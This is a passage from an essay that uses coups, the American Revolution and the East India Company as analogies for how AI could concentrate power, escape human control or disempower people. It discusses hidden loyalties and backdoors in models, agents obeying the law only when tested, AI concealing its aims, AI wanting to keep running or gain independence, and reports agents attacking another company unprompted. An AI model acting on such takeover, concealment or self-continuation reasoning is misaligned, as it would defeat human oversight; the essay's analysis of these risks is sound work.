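Each factor makes the others more likely. For example, a company head whose research was done by AI systems that obeyed nobody else could have them build hidden loyalties into later models, and no human employee would be there to object or tell the press. A leader who wasn't planning a coup might also get openly obedient AI systems simply by insisting during a crisis that the armed forces must follow orders.

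A ruler would need to automate only part of the army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that some needed only a few battalions because other forces stayed out. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems. La Boétie's six thousand would then lose both the wealth they gained from the tyranny and their power to end it.

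All of this requires AI much more capable than today's, and the first two factors also require institutions to give it important jobs. Forethought recommends spreading access to the best AI among companies, courts, legislatures and auditors, so that no group has an overwhelming advantage. This would help less against a head of state who already commands a loyal automated army, because advice from an equally capable AI can't physically stop the army's robots.

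### AI systems that need nobody

To survive without people, an AI system would have to replace far more of them than a dictator would. It would need machines to mine copper, make chips, repair power lines and build more machines. Until it had those machines, it would soon shut down if it killed or drove away the people who keep it running. This dependence gives people some protection today, but it doesn't guarantee their consent. A system could pay people who didn't know who was employing them, or work through a ruler who thought he was in charge.

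Dictators who replace their soldiers and officials with AI systems are still vulnerable, because they depend entirely on those systems, as Hume's sultan depended on his Mamluks. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup using AI systems with hidden aims, and that the coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves. By then the ruler would have removed the human soldiers who might have helped resist them.

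A ruler's need for people's labor protects them only weakly. The East India Company ruled India through an army made up mostly of Indians, but these soldiers did not control what the Company did with their country.

### Watching everyone

Surveillance has also depended on large numbers of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of some 16 million. Most states could not afford that many people, and the staff could leak secrets or stop believing in the regime.

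Patel discussed how AI changes this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. He predicted that within 20 years AI systems would make up 99 percent of the workforce in the military, government and private companies. He was responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department had then declared the company a supply chain risk. Patel thought the government was entitled to buy from somebody else, but not to threaten to destroy a company for refusing to sell.

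Patel calculated what it would cost to have AI monitor all 100 million security cameras in the United States. If a model processes one frame every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera costs about $315 a year and all of them cost about $30 billion. He expects prices to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the total to about $300 million two years later.

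Describing a picture is much easier than following a suspect through a city, and police would still have to act on what the model found. But the calculation still shows that a lack of staff will not prevent mass surveillance for much longer. A refusal by one company may not prevent it either. Kapp had no substitute for the ministry officials in Berlin who refused to sign for him, whereas Patel expects that by 2028 anyone will be able to download a model good enough for mass surveillance. He therefore puts more hope in a political norm against using AI in this way.

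### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its user asked. It distinguishes two ways people keep economies and governments working in their interest. One is deliberate, through votes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. The other is through these institutions' need for people. States that needed taxpayers, skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and grant political rights, and companies have to produce what people want because people have wages to spend.

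Labor has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of income. A state that taxed AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income rather than taxes on its people, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

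Kulveit and colleagues argue that having governments tax AI companies and share out the money would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who used to support the government with their taxes would depend on it for their income, and a government that controls everyone's income is hard to oppose. Competition would also make it hard to avoid handing decisions to AI, because a company or country that insisted on human decisions could lose to one that didn't.

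The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, probably because its democracy was already well established. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed many countries over long periods, concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals do not generally make governments more authoritarian. Pensioners in democracies also keep a good deal of influence without working, because they vote in large numbers. Strong institutions might therefore keep serving people who are no longer useful to them. But Norway still relies on Norwegians as police and officials, and its pensioners live among relatives who work. No country has yet tested whether elections would still bind a government that needed neither its citizens' money nor their obedience.

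Events happen in a different order in Forethought's scenario, where somebody has to decide to seize power and others may notice in time. In the gradual version, each decision to use AI may be sensible and popular. Warning signs would include a long fall in labor's share of income and a growing share of public revenue from AI companies. People would have to respond to these signs while strikes could still do damage.

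### Could AI systems refuse orders?

The main reply to these arguments is that an AI soldier or official need not obey every order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a person and have no fear of prison. It uses a Supreme Court judge's example of a president who orders a team of elite soldiers to assassinate a rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and can go to prison if they don't, but AI henchmen might carry out the order.

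O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for analogues to this status in existing law, including Spain's. Congress could then refuse to fund AI agents for police work, prosecutions or prisons until the government showed that the agents would obey the law.

Such agents might sometimes do better than people. An army of them would have defended the elected German government in 1920, when human generals put comradeship ahead of their orders. They could also apply the same rules in every city, and they would have no families for anyone to threaten.

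The proposal works only if developers can train agents to obey the law, and present systems do not do so reliably. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. An agent might also obey the law only when it detects a test, or have a backdoor that switches off its limits when someone enters a secret phrase. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge these problems and want researchers to work on them before governments rely on the agents.

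It is also unclear who would decide what the law says. In Moscow the plotters held some of the state's highest offices and claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, while Yeltsin declared their orders illegal. An AI army would have had to choose between them. Forethought points out that training AI systems to defer to a court or committee would let that body stage a coup itself, and that letting the systems interpret the law themselves could allow someone to exploit a loophole. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law before acting.

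The officers in Moscow had more than legal reasons for holding back. They did not want to kill hundreds of people, and they expected to take the blame. They also decided separately, in different units, so the plotters could not win them all over by persuading one man. A thousand robots running the same model would share its flaws, so anyone who retrained or deceived the model would control all of them.

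Forethought therefore suggests several limits that don't rely on an AI system's judgment. Different officers could each command a small share of the autonomous weapons, and people could keep a simple remote switch that turns the weapons off. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising. A ruler would still need to find people willing to shoot, as the plotters needed to in 1991. This rule would work only while the human army remained strong enough to matter and nobody could secretly remove the rule from the weapons' software.

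## Rebel colonies: the American Revolution

The thirteen American colonies began as small settlements that needed English supplies and protection. By 1775 they had about two and a half million people, many of whom rejected terms that their great-grandparents had accepted. Britain found plenty of soldiers willing to shoot at the colonists but still could not govern them. By analogy, a community of AIs that starts out dependent on its founder could grow until it is able to refuse the founder's terms, and the founder could then no longer control it.

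Colonial comparisons for AI usually put people in the place of the colonized. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* likens a superintelligence with harmful aims to the European states that carved up Africa. A reply in the discussion *Why not wait on AI risk* notes that those states divided whole continents while constantly fighting each other. In the American comparison, people are the mother country and AI takes the place of the colonies. Nobody seems to have worked this version out in detail, so this section tests the comparison rather than refuting an existing position.

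The analogy with rebel colonies is close to some other arguments about AI independence. A comment in *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI* predicts that human power will fade without a coup, as AI systems become more autonomous and legally independent. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving legal freedoms to AI agents that want autonomy, so that they have less reason to deceive people.

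The Revolution could support three claims about AI: that control weakens as the dependent party grows, that the founder gets a long warning, and that the founder can survive the break and prosper. One can accept any of them without accepting the others.

### Who plays the colony

The colony could stand for AI systems or for a company that owns them. If it stands for AI systems, the founders are the company that trained them and the society that supplies their chips and electricity. The systems would be independent if they controlled their own weights and compute and could ignore orders. If the colony stands for a company, the founder is the government under whose laws it grew.

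Massachusetts was both a company and a colony. Charles I chartered the Massachusetts Bay Company in 1629, and its leaders took the charter to America the next year, out of easy reach of officials in London. They turned the company into a government, and the Crown did not manage to cancel the charter until 1684.

A modern company would find it harder than the colonies did to break away from its government. Its directors live where police can arrest them, and many of its staff would probably side with the government in a serious conflict. AI systems acting for themselves would have neither weakness, so they are a more demanding test of the comparison than companies are.

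### A population that doubled every 25 years

The colonies were visibly growing. In his 1751 essay *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, People of Countries, Etc*, Benjamin Franklin estimated that more than a million English people lived in North America, although barely 80,000 had come by sea. He attributed the difference to cheap land. A laborer could soon save enough to buy a farm, so people married young and had large families. Franklin supposed that an American marriage produced eight children, of whom four grew up. Each couple would then leave four adults, so if people married at about 20, the population would double every 20 years.

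For his forecast, Franklin used a more cautious doubling time of 25 years. Four doublings in a century would turn one million people into 16 million, more than lived in England. The estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Colonial and Pre-Federal Statistics* are close to his. They rise from 1,170,760 people in 1750 to 2,780,369 in 1780, doubling about every 24 years, though they include enslaved Africans, whom Franklin left out of his million. A table from Lumen Learning gives 23.2 million for the United States in 1850, when England had about 17 million.

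The balance between the two sides therefore shifted slowly but substantially. England had about 20 people for every colonist in 1700 and about three in 1770.

### Governing across an ocean

While France held Canada, the colonists needed British protection. Britain took Canada in the peace of 1763 and then tried to make the colonists pay more of the cost of their defense. In 1765 Parliament taxed their newspapers and legal papers through the Stamp Act. Before the tax began, crowds frightened nearly all the stamp distributors into resigning, and colonists boycotted British goods. British merchants complained about their losses, and Parliament repealed the act within a year.

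By March 1775 Parliament had closed the port of Boston and was trying to punish Massachusetts into submission. Edmund Burke, in *On Moving His Resolutions for Conciliation with the Colonies*, urged the House of Commons to make peace instead. He counted two million colonists of European descent and at least 500,000 others. He warned that while members debated how to govern two million people, they would find millions more to manage.

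*Burke's Speech on Conciliation with America* gives six causes of the colonists' resistance, the last of which is distance: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution." News of the first fighting, on 19 April 1775, took almost six weeks to reach London. The rebels' version arrived nearly two weeks before the official one because they had hired a faster ship. In May 1777 the minister running the war wrote to General William Howe that he trusted Howe would finish his campaign in Pennsylvania in time to help an army coming down from Canada. Howe got the letter in mid-August, when he was far to the south. The army from Canada surrendered at Saratoga that October.

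Britain had governed the colonies across the same ocean for 150 years through people who lived there, so distance alone would not have defeated it. When Parliament took away the old government of Massachusetts, ministers expected the colonists to submit as soon as they experienced anarchy. But Burke reported that the province had gone nearly a year without a governor or judges and was functioning fairly well. In Virginia, the royal governor admitted that people obeyed the rebels' committees far better than they had ever obeyed him, and Burke concluded that "obedience is what makes government", whatever the government is called.

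The British army could take any port it wanted, and it held New York for seven years, but it usually controlled only the land near its camps. Ministers hoped that loyalists, the colonists who still supported the king, would govern the rest. Historians estimate that about a fifth of white colonists were loyalists, and some 19,000 served in loyalist regiments. Many others kept quiet because the army tended to move on and leave its supporters unprotected from the rebels. About 60,000 loyalists had left the country by the end of the war.

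### A weak union with a strong ally

The rebels won although their thirteen governments barely cooperated. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, so it printed paper dollars. By 1780 it was exchanging them at 40 to one. The states did not finish ratifying their first constitution until March 1781, seven months before the last major battle. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked a tax on imports that nearly every other state had accepted.

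France made up for much of this. Most of the gunpowder the Americans used in the first years of the war came from abroad, a lot of it from French suppliers. After Saratoga, France entered the war openly. At Yorktown in October 1781, French troops made up nearly half of the besieging army, and a French fleet kept the Royal Navy from rescuing the 7,000 or more soldiers trapped there. By then Britain was also fighting Spain and the Dutch, and Parliament lost the will to continue in America.

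The colonies' size made them hard to govern, but it didn't guarantee victory in 1781. Without French help, the war might have gone on for years or ended in a compromise. The Revolution is therefore good evidence that a founder loses routine control over a large, uncooperative population, but weaker evidence that such a population can always win a war.

### Does control weaken as AI systems grow?

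Growth weakened Britain's control because the colonists fed, armed and governed themselves. AI systems currently depend on machines that other people own, usually in the developer's own country, and the owners can switch them off. A million instances in a data center whose operator is willing to cut the power are under firmer control than a thousand Massachusetts farmers were. Growth in the number of instances would weaken control once they had compute that nobody could or would shut down.

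Dependence on AI could make people unwilling to shut it down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares future AI to the power grid, which a country can't turn off without enormous harm. Stopping AI systems that ran supply chains and defenses would do similar harm. Britain depended much less on its American colonies. It could lose their trade for years without going hungry, yet a boycott still got the Stamp Act repealed.

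*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model to show how people might lose the ability to do without AI. In it, people who stay independent of AI have fewer children, by a fraction c. In each generation there is a probability p that the AI systems fail, and then only the independent people have any children. Suppose that a share q of the population is independent. An ordinary generation multiplies the population by 1 − cq, and a generation with a failure multiplies it by q(1 − c). Long-run growth then depends on

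(1 − p) log(1 − cq) + p log(q(1 − c)),

which is highest when q = p/c, provided that p is smaller than c. If independence costs 10 percent and failures have a 5 percent chance, half the population should stay independent. If better engineering cuts the chance of failure to 0.5 percent, only 5 percent should.

More reliable AI therefore leaves fewer people who can manage without it, and they may be too few to penalize AI systems. Real societies don't change by natural selection over a few years, so the model is only an illustration. But companies face a similar choice about whether to pay for spare human staff, and competition between them works much faster than reproduction.

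Merging would remove the divisions that helped Britain. A fifth of the white population took Britain's side, and thirteen assemblies argued over who should pay. If AI systems merged their knowledge and aims into a single system, it would have no rival assemblies, and no loyalists unless the whole system was loyal. AI supply is already fairly concentrated. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of business use of language models through APIs, so one company's failure could affect many businesses at once. These companies are still rivals, and each could help a government resist another's systems. The thirteen states won without being united, so the dependent party can have an advantage without merging, though merging would add to it.

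Fast AI systems would have time to act before their overseers could respond, much as the American colonists had before Britain could. In 1775, sending an order to America and getting an answer took about three months. An AI system that thought 50 times faster than its overseers would do three months' worth of thinking in less than two days, so a committee that took a weekend to reply would leave it about as much time to itself as the colonists had. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) predicts that advanced AI will run at many times human speed. Unlike Britain, however, overseers can pause the instances while they think, as long as they control the hardware.

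The claim that control weakens with growth therefore holds for AI only once switching the systems off would do the founder too much harm. After that, speed and merging make the founder's position worse than Britain's was.

### How much warning would people get?

Britain had decades of warning. The Swedish botanist Pehr Kalm visited New York in 1748 and recorded a prediction he heard there that the colonies could form an independent state within 30 to 50 years. They declared independence 28 years later. Kalm thought the French in Canada were the main reason the colonies stayed obedient.

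Copying could shorten such a period drastically. Between 1700 and 1770 the colonial population doubled about three times. If the compute for running AI doubled every year, the number of instances could grow by the same factor in about three years. In the 12 years between the peace of 1763 and the outbreak of fighting, the colonial population grew by about 40 percent, while 12 yearly doublings would multiply the number of instances by 4,096. Compute may not keep growing that fast, because chips and power stations take time to build, but a large stock of idle chips would allow a far more sudden jump in the number of instances.

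The colonies' growth was also a poor guide to their loyalty. In 1751 Franklin, who later signed the Declaration of Independence, welcomed the growing population as an "accession of power to the British empire" and a market for its manufactures. In July 1775, with the war under way, Congress petitioned the king for reconciliation, and a year later it declared independence. British ministers could have known for 25 years that the colonists would one day be able to leave, but they had only a few years' warning that the colonists might want to, and many misread the warning.

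People can similarly count AI chips and measure what models can do, but they can much less reliably find out what a system would do once nobody could stop it. An AI system might also have reason to hide its aims, whereas the colonists mostly argued in public, in pamphlets and petitions that anyone in London could read, because they hoped to persuade Parliament. A founder therefore can't be assumed to get long warning with AI unless somebody deliberately slows the growth or takes steps to detect disloyalty early.

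### The hopeful reading

Britain came out of the Revolution much better than many people had feared. In a 1755 pamphlet excerpted by the National Humanities Center (2009), the Boston doctor William Clarke had warned that if France took the colonies, Britain would become "nothing more than a Province of France". Neither happened. The war nearly doubled the national debt, but Britain kept Canada and its navy, expanded in India and led the industrial revolution.

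Britain also kept its American customers. In the peace of 1783 it accepted a border on the Mississippi, partly because Lord Shelburne, the prime minister who began the negotiations, cared more about future trade than about territory. British exports to America had returned to roughly their prewar level by 1784, although Britain shut American ships out of its Caribbean islands. An editor's notes to Burke's speech quote the politician Richard Cobden, who wrote in the 1830s that Britain did nearly twice as much business with the United States as with any other country. The notes add that in the year to June 1873 more than half of American exports went to England. Much of that was cotton, which enslaved people had grown until 1865 without sharing in the profits.

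Some people in Britain had recommended this outcome. Josiah Tucker, a clergyman who wrote on economics, argued in 1774 for letting the colonies go, because they would keep buying British goods as long as the goods were cheap. Adam Smith thought in 1776 that a friendly separation would save the cost of defending them and turn quarrelsome subjects into allies. Tucker and Smith judged the trade better than Burke, who sympathized with the colonists but compared the idea of letting them go to the behavior of peevish children who will take nothing if they can't have everything.

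Shared culture helped too. The colonists, Burke said, were devoted to liberty "according to English ideas, and on English principles". Those ideas made them refuse the taxes, but the common culture also gave both sides the same language, similar law and an idea of what a fair settlement would look like. AI models learn from human writing, and might likewise take from it both a wish for independence and a sense of what they owe to others. Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* discusses Robin Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values of the future. Hanson argues that AI systems are closer to descendants, and that every generation has had to accept that its descendants would change things.

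The colonists also had limited aims, since they wanted to govern themselves but not to rule England. AI systems might likewise want only modest things, such as to keep running and to choose their own work. Fighting people for more would be risky and wasteful, and *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that a legal route to independence could build trust and leave both sides better off. If so, trying to keep control forever could cause the conflict people fear, as Parliament's attempts to punish Massachusetts helped cause a war.

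### What the hopeful reading needs

Trade made peace valuable to both sides because Americans needed British cloth and tools, and British merchants needed American buyers. If AI systems became independent of human labor, they might want little that people make. Economists point out that trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything, because the better one gains by concentrating on what it does best, but the weaker party may still earn very little. If 50 cents' worth of compute can do an hour of a person's work, nobody will pay that person much more than 50 cents for it, and copying lets the supply of cheap AI work grow until it meets the demand.

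In Fearon's account, two sides have room for a settlement because war would harm them both, and lost trade is part of that harm. If there were no trade to lose, peace would depend on the damage each side could still do to the other and on any concern the AI systems had for people. People who owned land, mines or power stations would still have something to sell, but only if the AI systems respected their ownership.

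The colonists' limited aims are also less reassuring than they seem, because 3,000 miles of ocean and the Royal Navy would have kept them from conquering England even if they had wanted to. They invaded Canada in 1775 and failed. They expanded most to the west, where they met the least resistance. Britain had forbidden settlement beyond the Appalachians in 1763, partly to avoid wars with the Native nations who lived there. Settlers crossed anyway, and Burke told Parliament that it could not station garrisons everywhere to stop them. The treaty of 1783 gave the United States the land as far as the Mississippi without mentioning those nations, and over the next 60 years settlers and the American government took nearly all of it.

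People would share their land and power stations with AI systems, so they could end up in the Native nations' position rather than Britain's. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes a case in which the founders of a settlement also had no ocean to protect them. After the Roman army left Britain, local rulers are supposed to have settled Saxon warriors on good land in the east in return for defense. When payments faltered, the Saxons demanded more, then rebelled and took much of the lowlands, so the rulers in this story fared much worse than George III. The story depends heavily on the monk Gildas, who wrote several generations later, and historians doubt many of its details.

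The hopeful outcome therefore requires AI systems whose aims stay limited even when they could take more, and people who keep something the systems want or can't safely seize. Britain could let its colonies go and still have its own farms, army and navy. A society that freed its AI systems while relying on them for food, power and defense would have no such fallback. Smaller steps would be safer. For example, a legislature could let an AI system hold money in an account that a court can freeze, long before letting it own the chips it runs on.

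## Ruling companies: the East India Company

The tea that protesters threw into Boston harbor in December 1773 belonged to the East India Company. The Company was nearly bankrupt, and Parliament had let it sell tea cheaply in America to help rescue it. While Britain was losing its thirteen colonies, it was also struggling to control a company that ruled more people than lived in Britain, though the state eventually succeeded.

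Dalrymple (2026), a historian who has written four books on the Company, argues in *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* that technology companies have begun to resemble sovereign states, as the Company did. The essay is the Italian version of one he wrote for the New York Times that August. SpaceX launched about three-quarters of everything that went into orbit in 2025. According to the essay's reprint in DT Next, SpaceX's Starlink satellites sustained the Ukrainian war effort after Russian strikes destroyed communications on the ground. Dalrymple was less worried in 2019, when he called modern corporations "tame beasts" compared with the Company, as quoted by History News Network.

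Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* reports his hopeful conclusion that the Company's end shows that "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. He thinks governments still have the means to do this but lack the nerve.

Some of his comparisons exaggerate the size of the companies. He compares Nvidia's market value of over five trillion dollars with Germany's yearly output, but a market value is the price of all the profits that investors expect in the future. A year of Nvidia's sales would look far smaller beside Germany's output. The lesson about states depends on why Britain won, not on this comparison.

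### From a charter to an empire

Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade from the Cape of Good Hope east to the Strait of Magellan. The charter gave the Company little protection, since the monarch could cancel it with two years' notice and little justification (Bogart, 2017, *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*). Charters from the 1660s onward explicitly let the Company make war on non-Christian rulers.

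Governments used the Company's monopoly to get money. In 1641 Charles I made the Company lend him its whole stock of pepper, worth £63,283, and he never fully repaid it. In 1697 William III needed cash for a war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000, but a rival group offered £2 million, and Parliament gave the rivals the trade. The two companies later merged, and the government took another £1.2 million from them as an interest-free loan. By the middle of the eighteenth century Britain had steadier politics and better ways to borrow, and the government began to leave each charter alone until it expired.

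At first the Company had only trading posts in India, with a few guards. It began to raise larger forces in the 1740s, when Britain and France fought there. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, India's richest province, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with the help of a Royal Navy squadron, then made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of the larger army out of the fight. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal.

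In 1765, after the Company won another victory, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company could then pay soldiers with Indian taxes, use them to take more territory, and tax that too. NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, a Hindi report on Dalrymple's essay, says that the Company raised taxes even during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates about ten million.

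### The size of the army and the votes in Parliament

Dalrymple gives the Company 200,000 soldiers by 1803, twice as many as the British Army, and NDTV gives it 260,000 at its height. The encyclopedia article *Indian Army* gives lower and more detailed figures. It lists 6,680 soldiers in Bengal, 9,000 in Madras and 2,550 in Bombay in 1763, and 64,000 each in Bengal and Madras and 26,500 in Bombay by 1805. The 1805 total of 154,500 was roughly as many regulars as Britain had by then for the war against Napoleon. Course notes from NIOS, India's open school, put the three armies at about 200,000 in 1824, so the larger numbers probably belong to later decades. However, the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 by the early nineteenth century, without a breakdown. In all these sources, the great majority of the soldiers were Indian.

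The claims about Parliament are harder to reconcile. Dalrymple says about 40 percent of members held shares, whereas NDTV says about a quarter held shares or drew Company pay in the 1770s. Dalrymple also says around one in 20 members sat on the Company's board. That can't have been true at any one time, because one in 20 of the 558 members would be 28 people and the board had only 24 seats. Bogart found between four and nine directors in the Commons in the parliaments from 1722 to 1747.

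Owning shares also doesn't show how a member voted. Bogart's figures for members who represented the Company's interests, taken from the historian C. H. Philips, are a better guide to its power. There were 57 in 1784, 101 at the peak in 1805 and 62 in 1818, or between 9 and 15 percent of the House. They didn't vote as a bloc. Of the 69 in 1790, 35 supported the government and 25 the opposition. The Company was a large lobby that could make trouble for a weak government, but it never controlled Parliament.

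### A rescue with conditions

Politicians were slow to understand what the Company had become. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, writes that most members of Parliament in the 1760s were ill-equipped to deal with Indian problems because the subject had hardly come up before. They did see the Company as a source of revenue, and from 1767 they made it pay the state £400,000 a year.

The Company could not afford this for long. It was fighting expensive wars, the famine had damaged Bengal, and shareholders had voted themselves high dividends. In June 1772 a London banker who had bet against Company shares fled abroad without paying his debts, and banks began to fail across Britain. The Company had warehouses full of tea it couldn't sell, and the Bank of England refused to keep lending to it.

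In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million, and Parliament took some control in return. The Regulating Act limited dividends until the Company repaid the loan. It created a royal court at Calcutta and a governor-general in Bengal with a council of four, and it named all five men. The directors also had to show ministers their letters from India. The Company repaid the loan in 1777, but Parliament kept the controls.

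In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a stronger bill, which would have given the government of India to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company's directors and shareholders allied with George III, who disliked Fox, and together they defeated the bill in the House of Lords and brought down the government. William Pitt's gentler India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, a group of ministers and officials who could read and change the Company's orders on war, government and taxation. The directors kept their trade and the right to hand out jobs, which made the Act much easier for them to accept.

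Parliament had already passed both Acts when the impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, began in Westminster Hall in February 1788. Dalrymple nevertheless calls the impeachment the start of the effort to rein in the Company. The trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal. It made Company rule a public scandal, but ministers gained daily power over India through the routine work of the Board of Control.

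### From trader to department of state

The Company lost its trade next. In 1813 manufacturers and merchants in the north of England, led by Manchester and Liverpool, sent Parliament 130 petitions against its monopoly. The Company was also unlucky, because a gunman had killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and an election followed. Among members who represented the Company, the share on the government's side fell from 57 percent to 28 percent just before the vote. Parliament opened trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, when the Company stopped trading and became a contractor that governed India for the state.

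In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Bengal army rebelled, and most of its regiments joined them or broke up. Anger at annexations, fears for their religion and a rumor that rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat all contributed. Deposed rulers and many civilians joined the rebellion. Britain used its own regiments, new recruits from Punjab and the armies of Madras and Bombay, which mostly stayed loyal, to win a brutal war. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858.

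Ministers had thus controlled the Company for 74 years before they abolished its rule in 1858, so the abolition is a poor example of a state defeating an independent corporate army. Shareholders kept receiving a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent out of Indian taxes until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock. Indians remained under foreign rule, now by the British government instead of the Company.

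### What the Company could not do without

Britain won because the Company needed several things that the state controlled. It needed a charter, which Parliament had to renew every ten or twenty years. It needed credit, and in 1772 only the government could lend enough. It needed the Royal Navy to keep the French out of India, and it borrowed regular British regiments whenever a war went badly.

The Company also needed people, who had interests of their own. In the 1770s Philip Francis, a member of the governing council in Bengal, quarreled so bitterly with Hastings that they fought a duel. Francis was wounded, went home and helped Edmund Burke prepare Hastings's impeachment. When the Crown took over the army after the rebellion, Indian and European soldiers could change employers, but about 10,000 of the Europeans protested that nobody had asked them and took a discharge instead.

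The state also needed the Company, which is why bringing it under control took so long. Duties on Company trade supplied 7.5 percent of government revenue in 1770. Bogart explains that ministers didn't press the Company for more money in the 1780s because it was paying for the army that defended India against France.

### An AI company in the same position

Dalrymple infers that a government can bring an AI company under control even after it has acquired some of a state's powers. The inference holds as long as the company still needs things that the government can withhold. The four properties affect these needs differently.

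Copying would let an AI company's workforce grow much faster than the East India Company's armies, which took 42 years to grow about 8.5 times. But it would also make nationalization easier. A government that seized the weights and the chips would have the entire AI workforce the same day, and no instance could choose to leave. The government might still lack full control if someone had sent a copy of the weights abroad, or if the developers had trained the model to obey only them.

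AI's speed mostly favors the company over the legislature. Parliament took sixteen years after Plassey to pass the Regulating Act. Britain could tolerate the delay because letters took around six months to reach India, so the directors in London were almost as badly informed as Parliament and just as slow to give orders. An AI company's managers can work in the same building as systems that draft and revise a plan in an afternoon, while a legislature still needs months to pass a law.

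If a company's AI systems merged their knowledge and aims, there might be no one like Francis to bring evidence to its critics. Human employees can do this now, and they can also walk out. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They made the threat to support their chief executive, but employees could also use it against one. Once AI systems do most of the research, the threat loses much of its force. Independence from human labor therefore weakens a check inside the company even if the government keeps all its powers.

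### Companies as superhuman agents

Some writers argue that corporations are already superhuman agents. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* takes a warning about an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do what it wants, and responds that "we already have one of those". It grants that profit-seeking firms have done a lot of good, but they also do serious harm and may be getting better at making sure their own needs are met.

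According to *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech*, the science fiction writer uses the comparison to argue that we should worry less about superintelligence and more about existing machines that lack remorse and insight. He says of these machines that "we just call them corporations".

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts much of the comparison between corporations and future AI systems. Both pursue a narrow goal, and neither has to care about everything people value. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objects to concluding from this that fears about AI are absurd. He points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody concludes that such plants will never exist. A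 reader defended Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism, so he had no need to show that AI was safe. That is a fair reading of his main point, but it means the comparison offers no reassurance about AI.

Corporations are superhuman only in some ways, which weakens the reassuring argument that people have already kept control of something smarter than any person. Boeing can design a jet airliner, which no individual could do. But corporations gain this ability by dividing work among people, which helps much less when one person has to grasp the whole problem. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a single game of chess against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by voting on each move with advice from strong young players. They played far better than most of them could have alone, but still lost.

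Corporations also lack all four properties. A company can't copy its best engineer or make her think 50 times faster, and when two companies merge, their employees keep separate memories and often separate loyalties. Most importantly, every corporation consists of people who can refuse, resign, leak documents or go to prison. These limits are the main reasons governments can control corporations, and they would not apply to a company of AI systems. Governments' success in controlling ordinary companies, however clever those companies are, is therefore weak evidence that they could control AI.

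Even that success depended on where people lived. People in Britain lived with the East India Company fairly comfortably because Parliament could eventually regulate it, but people in Bengal had no vote and no say over the Company's taxes, and the famine came only four years after it began collecting them. A claim that "we" have lived with powerful corporations has to account for everyone those corporations governed.

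In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) prefer to compare these models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what millions of people know. For example, a buyer can learn from a price that copper is scarce without learning why. They think people mistake such systems for agents because stories about agents are easier to follow. Societies learned to live with earlier systems of this kind by inventing libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators, each of which took a long political effort.

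This advice is useful for chatbots and search tools but fits AI agents less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models simply sample and generate text and images, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up work and broke into another company's computers. A bureaucracy can do that too, but only through officials who know what they are doing.

### Could a company outgrow its government in months?

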